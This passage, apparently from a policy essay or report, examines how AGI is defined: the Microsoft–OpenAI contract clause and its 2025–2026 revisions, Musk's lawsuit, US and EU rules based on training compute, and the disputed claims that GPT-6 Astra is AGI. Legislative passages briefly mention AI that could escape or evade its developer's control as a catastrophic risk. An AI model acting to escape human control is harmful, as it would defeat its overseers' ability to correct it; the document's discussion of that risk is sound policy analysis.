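| October 2025 | OpenAI | An independent expert panel | Its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to research methods |
| April 2026 | Anyone, with no effect on payments | Nobody | Nothing |

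The 2019 contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI's charter has almost the same wording but refers to "systems" in the plural. If OpenAI had one program that outperformed people at legal work, another at accounting, and so on across most of the economy, the programs together might meet the charter's definition, but none would meet the contract's.

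The decision belonged to OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had six members when VentureBeat described the arrangement in November 2023. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises start-ups, said it was unusual for a board to make such a decision, but noted that this board owed its duty to OpenAI's mission and not to investors. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, saw no legal obstacle but thought a "big dispute" was possible if OpenAI was sincere about its mission, because Microsoft's commercial interests could directly conflict with that mission.

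Microsoft accepted these terms because its executives didn't expect them to matter. The Information reports that people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy in 2019, and court documents that GeekWire examined support this account. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI". Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, thought the real money would come from selling cloud computing to OpenAI. Microsoft therefore let OpenAI keep what it valued most, which Microsoft considered nearly worthless. Two companies can easily strike such a bargain while they disagree about whether AGI is likely, but it becomes much harder to live with once both think it is.

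The contract's definition was as hard to apply as the charter's, and OpenAI would both make any declaration of AGI and gain from it. But OpenAI still needed Microsoft's money and servers. In the month of VentureBeat's article, Altman said he hoped Microsoft would keep investing, because there was "a lot of compute to build out between here and AGI". Threatening a declaration was probably more useful to OpenAI than making one.

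The board was also less independent than it looked, because Microsoft, the company with the most to lose from a declaration of AGI, had helped choose the directors who could make one. The board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, and he returned within a week alongside new directors. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but Altman discussed the candidates by text message with its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Nadella and Scott rejected some of them, and Scott wrote "Strong strong no" of one.

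### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had added a financial condition. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, AGI had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also generate about $100 billion in returns for early investors. The report Willison quotes differs slightly, referring to systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits those investors were entitled to.

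The $100 billion threshold in the 2023 terms makes more sense as a repayment condition than as a definition of intelligence. OpenAI had capped its early investors' profits, and the caps allowed roughly $100 billion in total. Under the 2019 terms, Microsoft could have invested billions and lost its rights to new technology before earning much back. The 2023 terms let OpenAI end those rights only once its systems were capable of generating enough profit to pay early investors the full amount the caps allowed.

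A profit threshold for AGI could produce both false positives and false negatives. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising, and hardly anyone thinks a search engine is AGI. A company that built a system as good as any human expert might earn far less if its competitors had similar systems and prices fell.

The word "ability" would also have been open to dispute. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. To declare AGI before then, it would have had to base its case on what its systems could earn in the future, and Microsoft would have had strong reason not to accept that case until the profits arrived.

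OpenAI's 2023 contract used financial value as a test of whether the company had built AGI. Its 2018 term sheet, which appears in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), had instead advised investors to think of an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. When Altman sent the term sheet to Musk, he said he might want shares if OpenAI wasn't going to build AGI but would build "something valuable".

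### The expert panel

In 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft each wanted something from the other. OpenAI planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. GeekWire found that the 2019 terms let Microsoft block such a change, and that an investment led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing it by the end of the year. Microsoft wanted to be sure that a declaration of AGI wouldn't cut off its access to OpenAI's technology.

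Microsoft and OpenAI reached a deal on 28 October 2025 under which Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. According to OpenAI (2025), OpenAI would still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI's summary mentions no way for Microsoft to ask the panel for a ruling. GeekWire, by contrast, describes the panel as making the declaration itself.

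Verification of AGI would have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, so a later verdict would have benefited Microsoft at OpenAI's expense. Field (2025) wrote in *OpenAI has an AGI problem* that the new arrangements put OpenAI under more pressure than ever to achieve AGI. Microsoft also had one reason to want a declaration, because the deal allowed it to pursue AGI independently but limited the computing power for any models it built with OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared.

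An expert panel could stop OpenAI from judging its own success, but the experts would still have needed to know what counted as AGI. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, the companies didn't disclose the panel's members, its criteria or even what AGI meant. Altman and Nadella made clear on a joint podcast that they had no shared definition. People who agreed on every fact about the imaginary system Marten still reached different verdicts on it. If each panellist had brought their own definition, the choice of panellists could have decided the result.

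The new terms also depended less on AGI than the old ones. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. A dispute over the definition could therefore lead to that access ending sooner, but couldn't extend it past 2030.

The Decoder points out that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August. He may have been right about research, but a vague condition can still be useful in a negotiation because it gives each side something to worry about, and therefore something to trade.

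### The end of the clause

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the news did not change their relationship. They said the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were also unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). Outsiders could learn little from this because the companies had never published the definition. OpenAI could still declare that it had achieved AGI, and the panel could still reject the claim.

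Amazon's investment in OpenAI may also have depended on AGI. The Standard carried a report that Amazon would pay $35 billion of a planned $50 billion only if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or went public. GeekWire found that the filings contain a milestone that would force Amazon to pay, but its definition is redacted. Mentat quotes Altman's denial: "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." This doesn't quite answer the report, which described a deal that would pay out at AGI rather than stop. According to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, the Financial Times reported on 31 July that Amazon had completed the full investment. Amazon could pay early, so the payment doesn't show what the milestone was.

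Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement on 27 April. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. Brockman's remark in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract supports this reading.

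OpenAI gave up the option of declaring AGI to end its payments to Microsoft early. In return, as The Decoder explains, it could sell its products through any cloud provider, which index.vn says resolved a problem with its Amazon deal. Microsoft's licence still ran to 2032 but was no longer exclusive. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, and no panel could now end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring, so it would benefit from the company's growth whether or not the technology was called AGI.

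This ended the dispute without deciding what AGI meant. If the October 2025 terms had still been in force when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, lawyers might have asked whether his remark counted as a declaration of AGI. Because the clause was gone, the remark had no effect on the contract.

Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported on 28 July that Microsoft and OpenAI had revised their partnership "again". The article lists the same terms as the April deal: a non-exclusive licence until 2032, freedom to use other clouds, no more payments from Microsoft, and capped payments from OpenAI through 2030. Neither company seems to have announced another revision in July, so the article probably describes the April deal.

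### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project", as index.vn quotes it. OpenAI was worried about a race that left no time for precautions. The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

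A probability and a time limit make this commitment more specific than most statements about AGI, but it still isn't usable, because OpenAI would have to decide whether the other project shared its values, whether that project was ahead, and how likely it was to succeed. These are all matters of opinion, and the last also depends on what counts as AGI. OpenAI would never have to help another project as long as it believed it was in the lead.

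In March 2025, Anthropic, which presents itself as a company focused on safety, forecast powerful AI within two years. OpenAI could have treated this forecast as the trigger for its promise, but it could also have said, without breaking the promise, that it doubted the forecast or that Anthropic wasn't ahead. The promise also seems to have been written for a race with one clear leader. If several companies are close together, OpenAI can help one of them and the others will still be racing.

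The promise survived the 2025 restructuring, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. Not For Private Gain, a campaign about the restructuring, agrees, but indicates that the nonprofit lost its right to govern any AGI that someone develops. The main purpose of the 2019 licence was to give the nonprofit that right, so that investors would not control AGI.

On 26 April 2026, the day before the Microsoft amendment, OpenAI published a new set of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). According to index.vn, they leave out the charter's promise to step aside. It isn't clear whether they formally replace the charter. Euronews (2026) quotes a passage about society having to deal with "each successive level of AI capability". If AI advances through a series of levels, there may be no particular moment when a rival is close to AGI, and so no moment when OpenAI would have to stop competing.

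### What Musk's lawsuit settled

Elon Musk sued OpenAI twice over its mission. In the first lawsuit, filed in California in February 2024, he asked the court to declare that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence. He withdrew the suit a few months later, before a judge ruled on the question.

Musk's second lawsuit, against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, went to trial in April 2026. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and accused its leaders of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. He wanted OpenAI's for-profit structure undone and $150 billion in damages paid to a charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026).

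The trial established nothing about the legal meaning of AGI. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Because the claims failed on timing, the court didn't have to decide what OpenAI had promised or whether it had built AGI.

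Musk testified that OpenAI's founders had discussed a for-profit arm that would cease to exist once AGI was "figured out", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A judge trying to enforce this condition would have had even less guidance than Microsoft's lawyers, because "figured out" could mean that researchers understood how to build AGI, that they had a working prototype, or that it was safe to use.

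The exhibits are more informative because they show that OpenAI's founders had more than economic output in mind. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever warned Musk that the structure under discussion could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". The contract with Microsoft two years later defined AGI by its performance at paid work. A system could meet that definition without making anyone a dictator, especially if several companies had such a system.

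OpenAI's articles of incorporation commit it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but the statement of purpose that The Verge quotes doesn't define the term. The trial put the contract's definition on the public record but didn't establish that it also applies to OpenAI's charitable purpose.

### Superintelligence in American bills

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Most of the 21 witnesses represented technology companies. Leach argues that these witnesses used their account of what AI is and will become to make some kinds of regulation seem infeasible or even un-American.

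That influence had limits, since few AI companies would have asked for the bill that Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's leading Democrat and Republican, later introduced in September 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid companies to deploy an advanced AI system without taking part, with fines of at least $1 million a day.

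The bill defines two kinds of system by different criteria. An "advanced" system is one trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and this threshold brings a company into the programme. "Artificial superintelligence" is a system that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. The Department of Energy would have to propose ways of preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, possibly including nationalisation.

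The bill's standard for superintelligence is much lower than the one in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, because a system need only match people in most domains. Many writers would call such a system AGI. The bill also requires the potential to escape human control, so a system far cleverer than any person wouldn't qualify if its developer could show that it had no such potential.

These faults would matter a great deal if the definition triggered a ban. But its main purpose is to set out what officials should plan for, so they could start work without agreeing whether any existing system qualifies.

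Congress took a similar approach in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to study, among other things, which technologies could lead to AGI and what rival countries are doing. The committee must report by the end of January 2027. No company's rights depend on how the committee uses the term AGI, so there is little reason to fight over its meaning. The main danger is that the committee might prepare for one kind of AGI, such as a single system that can do everything, and overlook a set of narrower systems that could be just as important in a war.

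### Computing power as a substitute

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 regulate the most capable models without using AGI as a criterion. Their initial criterion is the amount of computing used to train a model, as in Blumenthal and Hawley's bill. Microsoft and OpenAI had also used computing power to set a limit on Microsoft's own AGI work.

A developer can estimate this amount before training begins. For a language model, a common approximation is

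$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of computing operations, $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just under the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$. One with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about $1.2 \times 10^{26}$, just over California's threshold of $10^{26}$.

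The EU's rules presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other criteria, including the model's benchmark results and whether it has at least 10,000 business users in the EU.

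SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Developers of these models must publish information about them and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Such an incident could involve, for example, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. A model could cause this much harm even if it did most human jobs very badly.

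| Test | How officials apply it | How a company might avoid it | How it could become outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence in the US bill | Judge three broad abilities | Argue that the system can't escape control | The concept could last, but people may keep changing what they count as human-level |
| AGI in the defence act | Study what might lead to it | No reason to | The committee could prepare for the wrong kind of system |
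| EU AI Act | Add up training operations, then consider other evidence | Train below the threshold and hope the Commission doesn't designate the model | Ordinary models could pass the threshold |
| SB 53 | Add up training operations and check revenue | Train below the threshold or keep revenue low | Dangerous models could need less computing |

The computing power used to train a model is a crude guide to what it can do. A company can train a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model may gain much of the large one's ability with far less computing. Improvements after training can also matter a lot, as Astra's results with different harnesses showed. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning towards the total, but better software around a model can improve its results without further training.

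A different weakness of the revenue test is that a well-funded company with no product, as Safe Superintelligence was in early 2025, could train an extremely capable model and face only the lighter duties under California law. The legislators presumably wanted to spare small businesses, but an AI company with very little revenue can still have an enormous budget.

Fixed thresholds also become less useful over time. As researchers find more efficient ways to train models, a system that once needed $10^{26}$ operations may need a tenth as many, so the law misses some models that pose a lot of risk. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford to pass the threshold with models that are no longer remarkable, and the law then burdens models that pose little risk.

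EU law partly keeps up with advances in AI. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as AI improves, and the Commission can change the numerical threshold. This works well for finding the leading models, but a model that falls behind them is as dangerous as it was before. In California, a state department must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but the legislature has to pass them.

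Despite these faults, a threshold for computing power is easier to enforce than a definition of AGI. Officials can use records of chips and training runs to check whether a model exceeds it, and a company knows in advance whether the rules will apply. Mistakes also do less harm. If the threshold covers a harmless model, its developer does some unnecessary testing and paperwork, whereas Microsoft would have lost years of payments if an expert panel had wrongly decided that OpenAI had built AGI.

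## How claims that AGI has arrived are made and judged

Since April 2026, no payment between OpenAI and Microsoft has depended on AGI, so OpenAI's executives can announce that AGI has arrived without affecting the companies' contract. By then, other people had been making similar announcements for more than three years. Each claim combines a standard for AGI with evidence that some system meets it, and critics have usually objected more to the standard than to the evidence.

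### Two claims from 2023

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, about their experiments with an early version of GPT-4. They used a definition of intelligence that 52 psychologists had endorsed in 1994, which covers reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas and learning quickly. Much of their evidence was striking examples, such as the model drawing a recognisable unicorn by writing code for a diagram, although it had learned only from text.

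Bubeck and colleagues called GPT-4 an early and incomplete version of AGI, which is a weaker claim than saying that AGI had arrived. According to Aguilera Briones, people largely agreed about what GPT-4 could do but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. Some of the facts were uncertain too, because most outsiders couldn't test that version of the model or check whether its training data contained examples similar to the test questions. Microsoft, where Bubeck and colleagues worked, had also invested billions of dollars in OpenAI.

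Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a bolder claim that October, writing that the leading language models were already AGI. They required generality but not human-level performance, and their evidence was that the models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. According to Musser, Agüera y Arcas considers language important because a model that predicts the next word of a text well must have learned a lot about the world as well as about grammar. He therefore suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader range of abilities. People can lose the ability to speak through brain damage and still play chess, but Agüera y Arcas sees no such separation between language and reasoning in the models.

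The two writers compared these models to ENIAC, a primitive but general-purpose computer from 1945. ENIAC shows that a machine can be general long before it is very good at anything. But computer scientists can state exactly what makes a computer general-purpose, while people disagree about how wide a range of abilities makes an intelligence general. Anyone whose definition of AGI also requires good performance had little reason to accept the claim.

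### The case for the models before Astra

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks published their *Nature* commentary in February 2026, seven months before Astra's release. They hold that a system has general intelligence if it has enough breadth to handle many kinds of cognitive task and enough depth to do them more than superficially. They don't require it to be perfect, do every possible task, work like a human mind or surpass people, because people don't ask these things of one another.

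Their evidence includes a 2025 Turing test in which judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person, and gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They reject the claim that intelligence requires a body, arguing that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. This is a good reply to anyone who says AGI needs a robot body, but Hawking had spent his first twenty years learning about the world with a working body.

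It is hard to decide how much counts as "enough". Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories. Chen and colleagues could treat this as a gap that a generally intelligent system may have, just as a person with severe amnesia can still be intelligent. An employer who needs someone to learn a job over several months might consider the same gap disqualifying. The commentary gives good reasons to reject impossible standards, but several achievable ones remain. If its own standard is right, AGI had arrived at least seven months before Brockman's claim.

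### What Brockman and Huang said

At the briefing on Astra, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to Astra. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would it take for AGI to have really arrived?"), distinguishes this from saying that Astra is AGI, which is a technical claim. Anyone who makes that claim should name a definition and show that Astra meets it. Saying that we are in an "AGI era" is a judgement about a period of history and leaves far more room for interpretation.

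In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) defends the historical reading by comparing Astra to the first smartphone, which began the smartphone era without having every feature of today's phones. Astra could likewise begin an AGI era without being AGI. But Brockman also made the stronger claim, saying in an interview quoted by the AGI Society, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

He didn't give a definition to support this. OpenAI's charter would require evidence that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and Bauschard points out that the public evidence doesn't show this. OpenAI has also described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson told Information Age that this sounds intuitive until someone tries to measure it, because it doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or which tools. OpenAI's leaders also disagreed about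 the company's progress. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), one expected AGI by the end of the year, another said the company was 80% of the way there, and Brockman said AGI had become a spiritual concept.

Three days after the briefing, Huang wrote that AGI had arrived and that it had taken only four years to get from ChatGPT to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and then to Astra. He also promised 400,000 more Nvidia chips, as reported in The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). 吴 reads the post as implying that huge amounts of computing produced a leap in intelligence, so the world needs even more. Nvidia would profit if people accepted this argument.

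Huang's standard for AGI has changed at least twice:

- In 2024 he said that AI might reach AGI within five years if AGI meant passing almost every test designed for humans.
- In March 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that "we've achieved AGI", as recounted in Fortune's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026). The test was now whether an AI could create a billion-dollar business. Huang had in mind an agent whose app is briefly popular before it "kind of dies away". According to R&D World, he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.
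- In September 2026 he named no standard.

TechSpot (2026) commented that both of that year's declarations of AGI's arrival sounded like attempts to sell chips. Between the two declarations, Huang played down AGI's importance, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter*.

Investors seem to have agreed with that. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported that the market didn't react to the September announcement. This is hard to interpret, because share prices would stay the same whether investors disbelieved Huang or had already expected a model as good as Astra. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Someone could consistently agree with Huang that AGI had arrived but draw the opposite conclusion about building more of it.

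### How others judged the claims about Astra

The AGI Society, which runs the annual conference on AGI, published its assessment a week after Astra's release. Since neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a test, the society checked Astra's results against tests that researchers had proposed. These included Turing's imitation game, Wozniak's coffee test, Nilsson's employment test and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from its design. They also included newer benchmarks for computer use, robotics and driving.

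The AGI Society found evidence that Astra has several of the abilities that researchers have proposed as components or signs of general intelligence. But there is no generally accepted test for general intelligence, so this evidence doesn't settle whether Astra has it. Some of the other proposed abilities also haven't been tested.

For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society's table relies on results from earlier GPT models. This matters little for the imitation game, since GPT-4.5 had already passed a version of it, although a more capable model isn't necessarily better at passing for a person. The Lovelace Test's criterion is a bigger problem than its missing results. Engineers can't explain in detail how a large neural network produces most of its answers, so almost any new answer might pass unless someone defines "account for" more strictly. A language model can't take the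 coffee test without a robot. A missing result isn't a failure, but anyone who claims that a system is *generally* intelligent needs evidence from a wide range of tests.

ARC Prize had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, where Astra scored less than two-thirds of the available points. That requirement could be disputed, since the standard harness makes the comparison with people less fair.

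The psychologist Gary Marcus proposed a different way of judging Astra. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, chose ten tasks and bet on whether AI systems would be able to perform at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if a panel of judges decides that AI has succeeded, and Brundage will give $20,000 if the panel decides it hasn't.

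The tasks include learning almost any new video game within hours and turning proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, judging by early reports, the model was a genuine advance, but that as far as he knew no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Within days, OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof, which Astra had formalized and verified. This suggests that AI is no longer far from being able to formalize any proof in the literature, though one proof doesn't establish that Astra can do so.

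The bet is much clearer than most arguments about AGI, but it isn't a perfect test. A reader of Marcus and Brundage objected that three of the tasks demand more than AGI, because they require Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. Hardly anyone can do even one of these. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks, so AI would need to do at least one of these three. The wording "AI systems" also seems to let different systems do different tasks. If so, eight specialised programs could win the bet for Brundage even if none of them were general.

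Other critics questioned how well Astra's test results predict its behaviour in practice. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. That is a poor explanation of the ARC result, because OpenAI's adapter contained no advice about the games. Huxiu's objection that Astra isn't reliable enough is better. When testers require it to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, it can work alone for only about a tenth as long.

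Huxiu also describes a San Francisco shop that an AI ran by itself. The shop lost $62,000 in its first four months, after the AI fell behind on the rent and approved leave requests too readily. This illustrates how an able system can still lack judgement, although many people who open shops also lose money.

### Moving the goalposts in both directions

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares AGI to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The Bay Area has no exact boundary, but a driver leaving New York can head towards it and cross most of the country before having to choose an address. AGI researchers in 2010 were similarly far from their destination. By 2026 they were close enough for the exact definition to matter, so we should expect some of the recent arguments about definitions even if everyone is honest.

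The comparison works less well if different definitions of AGI lead people to do different work. A company that wants AI to do paid work might train it on millions of examples of office tasks. A researcher who follows Chollet would want it to learn a new task from very few examples. The two projects could involve similar work for a long time, or they could diverge early.

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. They are describing the AI effect, in which people stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's argument that people do this to preserve humanity's special status. Chess seemed to require thought until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The Turing test was the best-known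 test of machine intelligence for decades, but when GPT-4.5 passed it in 2025, the result received little news coverage. A friend of the article's author suggested that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman.

Sceptics make the opposite complaint, that companies weaken the standard for AGI until their products meet it. Musser observes that the leading AI companies now try to erase the line between humans and machines. Huang's billion-dollar app is a good example of a weak standard, and the consultancy Forrester set another. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Astra's critics of shifting the standard towards superintelligence. But Forrester's own first stage of AGI only has to work "within a specific domain under close supervision", so it requires neither the generality that gave AGI its name nor the autonomy in OpenAI's charter.

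Both complaints can be right, since they concern different people. It is harder to tell whether a particular change of standard is justified or merely convenient.

One good reason to abandon a test is evidence that a system can pass it without having the ability it was meant to measure. In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of about 960 lines that beat the average human score on some IQ tests and could do nothing else. This was reason enough, without any prejudice against machines, to conclude that IQ tests don't measure a program's intelligence very well. Similarly, Deep Blue could play chess but not draughts. A critic who dismisses a new result should be able to point to a comparable failure, such as a closely related task that the system can't do.

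It also matters when a test or caveat was chosen. Before any model had come close to solving its benchmark, ARC Prize said that the benchmark couldn't prove AGI, so it can't have invented this caution to deny that Astra is AGI. Marcus and Brundage also chose their tasks long before Astra existed. Huang chose his billion-dollar example in the same conversation in which he said that AI had met it. Forrester described its stages of AGI in advance, so it can't have designed them around Astra, though this doesn't make them a good account of AGI. A late change isn't always suspicious, because people sometimes discover a test's flaws only when something passes it.

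Applying the new standard to people and to simpler machines also helps. If most adults would fail it, as they would a requirement to write a prize-winning book, the standard is too high for human-level intelligence. If a system can pass by making one popular app, the standard is probably too low.

Finally, people who change a standard should be able to say what would change their minds. Sceptics have interests here too. Marcus is well known for doubting generative AI, and ARC Prize needs benchmarks that AI hasn't solved. But Marcus has agreed to let judges decide whether he loses, and ARC Prize has admitted it was wrong to expect that AI would need more moves than people even in games the AI eventually solved. It found that once the best models understand a game, they generally play about as efficiently as people do.

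Huxiu argues that disagreement among experts is evidence that Astra isn't AGI, because the arguments would stop if AGI had arrived. But people who use different definitions can keep disagreeing however capable AI becomes, so by this reasoning a few critics could prevent any system from ever counting as AGI.

Old predictions provide another check on claims that AGI has arrived, because nobody can revise them now. In 1970, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight", according to Scientific American. Language models can discuss Shakespeare and tell jokes. Astra can't grease a car by itself, and it isn't clear what it would mean for it to have a fight. It is therefore an exaggeration to say either that AI has met every reasonable past standard or that only the companies' standards have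 been low enough for AI to meet.

### A framework for judging definitions

In June 2026, Aguilera Briones proposed a more systematic way to examine claims about AGI, called DAF-AGI, which stands for Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI. It doesn't define AGI. It assesses whether a definition is precise and stable enough to settle an argument, using five criteria:

1. *A workable test.* Competent people should be able to agree on whether a system has passed.
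2. *Generality.* The definition should require abilities in very different areas, or success in unfamiliar conditions, and nobody should be able to choose the tasks after seeing the results.
3. *Autonomy.* It should state whether the system has to act on its own. Either answer is acceptable.
4. *The standard of comparison.* If the system has to match people, the definition should specify which people and at what.
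5. *Stability.* Any revisions should be public and apply only to future results, and old results should still make sense afterwards.

Aguilera Briones applied these to one example from each of five families of definitions, and rated each example high, partial or low:

| Definition | Test | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforming people at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
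| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Morris and colleagues | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The ratings aren't combined into a total, because that would hide the differences. They also don't show which definition is true. A definition that required a system to match the median 16-year-old in ten named school subjects, without help, might rate high on everything, but few people would accept it as an account of general intelligence.

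A separate audit examines power: who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who decides whether a system meets the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal that decision, and who can revise the definition. OpenAI, for example, wrote its charter's definition and can revise it without explaining how. It could gain from declaring AGI, which helps raise money, or from denying it, which may reduce regulation. Chollet's benchmarks do better because they are public and have an open competition, though their designers still control the tasks. The audit doesn't produce a score, and a bad result doesn't show that a definition is wrong.

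Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under the performance definition, the weakest in the table. Aguilera Briones attributes some of its appeal to an ambiguity. "A well-educated adult" suggests the demanding standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, which covers ten abilities, but "many cognitive tasks" is much easier to satisfy because the person making the claim can choose the tasks. Aguilera Briones accepts that people can legitimately argue that the demanding definitions set the bar too high, but says this is an argument about which definition to use and should be made openly.

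Aguilera Briones concedes that, because one person did all the work, it shows only that the framework is coherent, and that nobody knows whether other people would give the same ratings. Grouping the definitions differently gave a similar result, but the same person did the regrouping.

The evidence about AI also dates from 2024 and 2025. When Aguilera Briones tested the claim against Chollet's definition, the best entry in the 2025 ARC competition had scored 24%. Astra, using OpenAI's adapter, has since nearly completed a newer ARC benchmark, so the verdict under Chollet's definition needs to be rechecked. The verdict under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition also rests on older models.

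The framework is of little use for judging the statements about Astra, because Brockman and Huang offered no definition to rate. The audit is easier to apply. Brockman helps run the company that built Astra, Huang's company sells the chips, and neither named anyone who could check or reject the claim.

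## How definitions change forecasts

Brockman and Huang did not define AGI when they announced that it had arrived, and people who forecast its arrival often don't define it either. The choice of definition can change a forecast by decades. In one large survey, AI researchers gave dates almost 70 years apart for two milestones that sound nearly identical.

### Every task or every job

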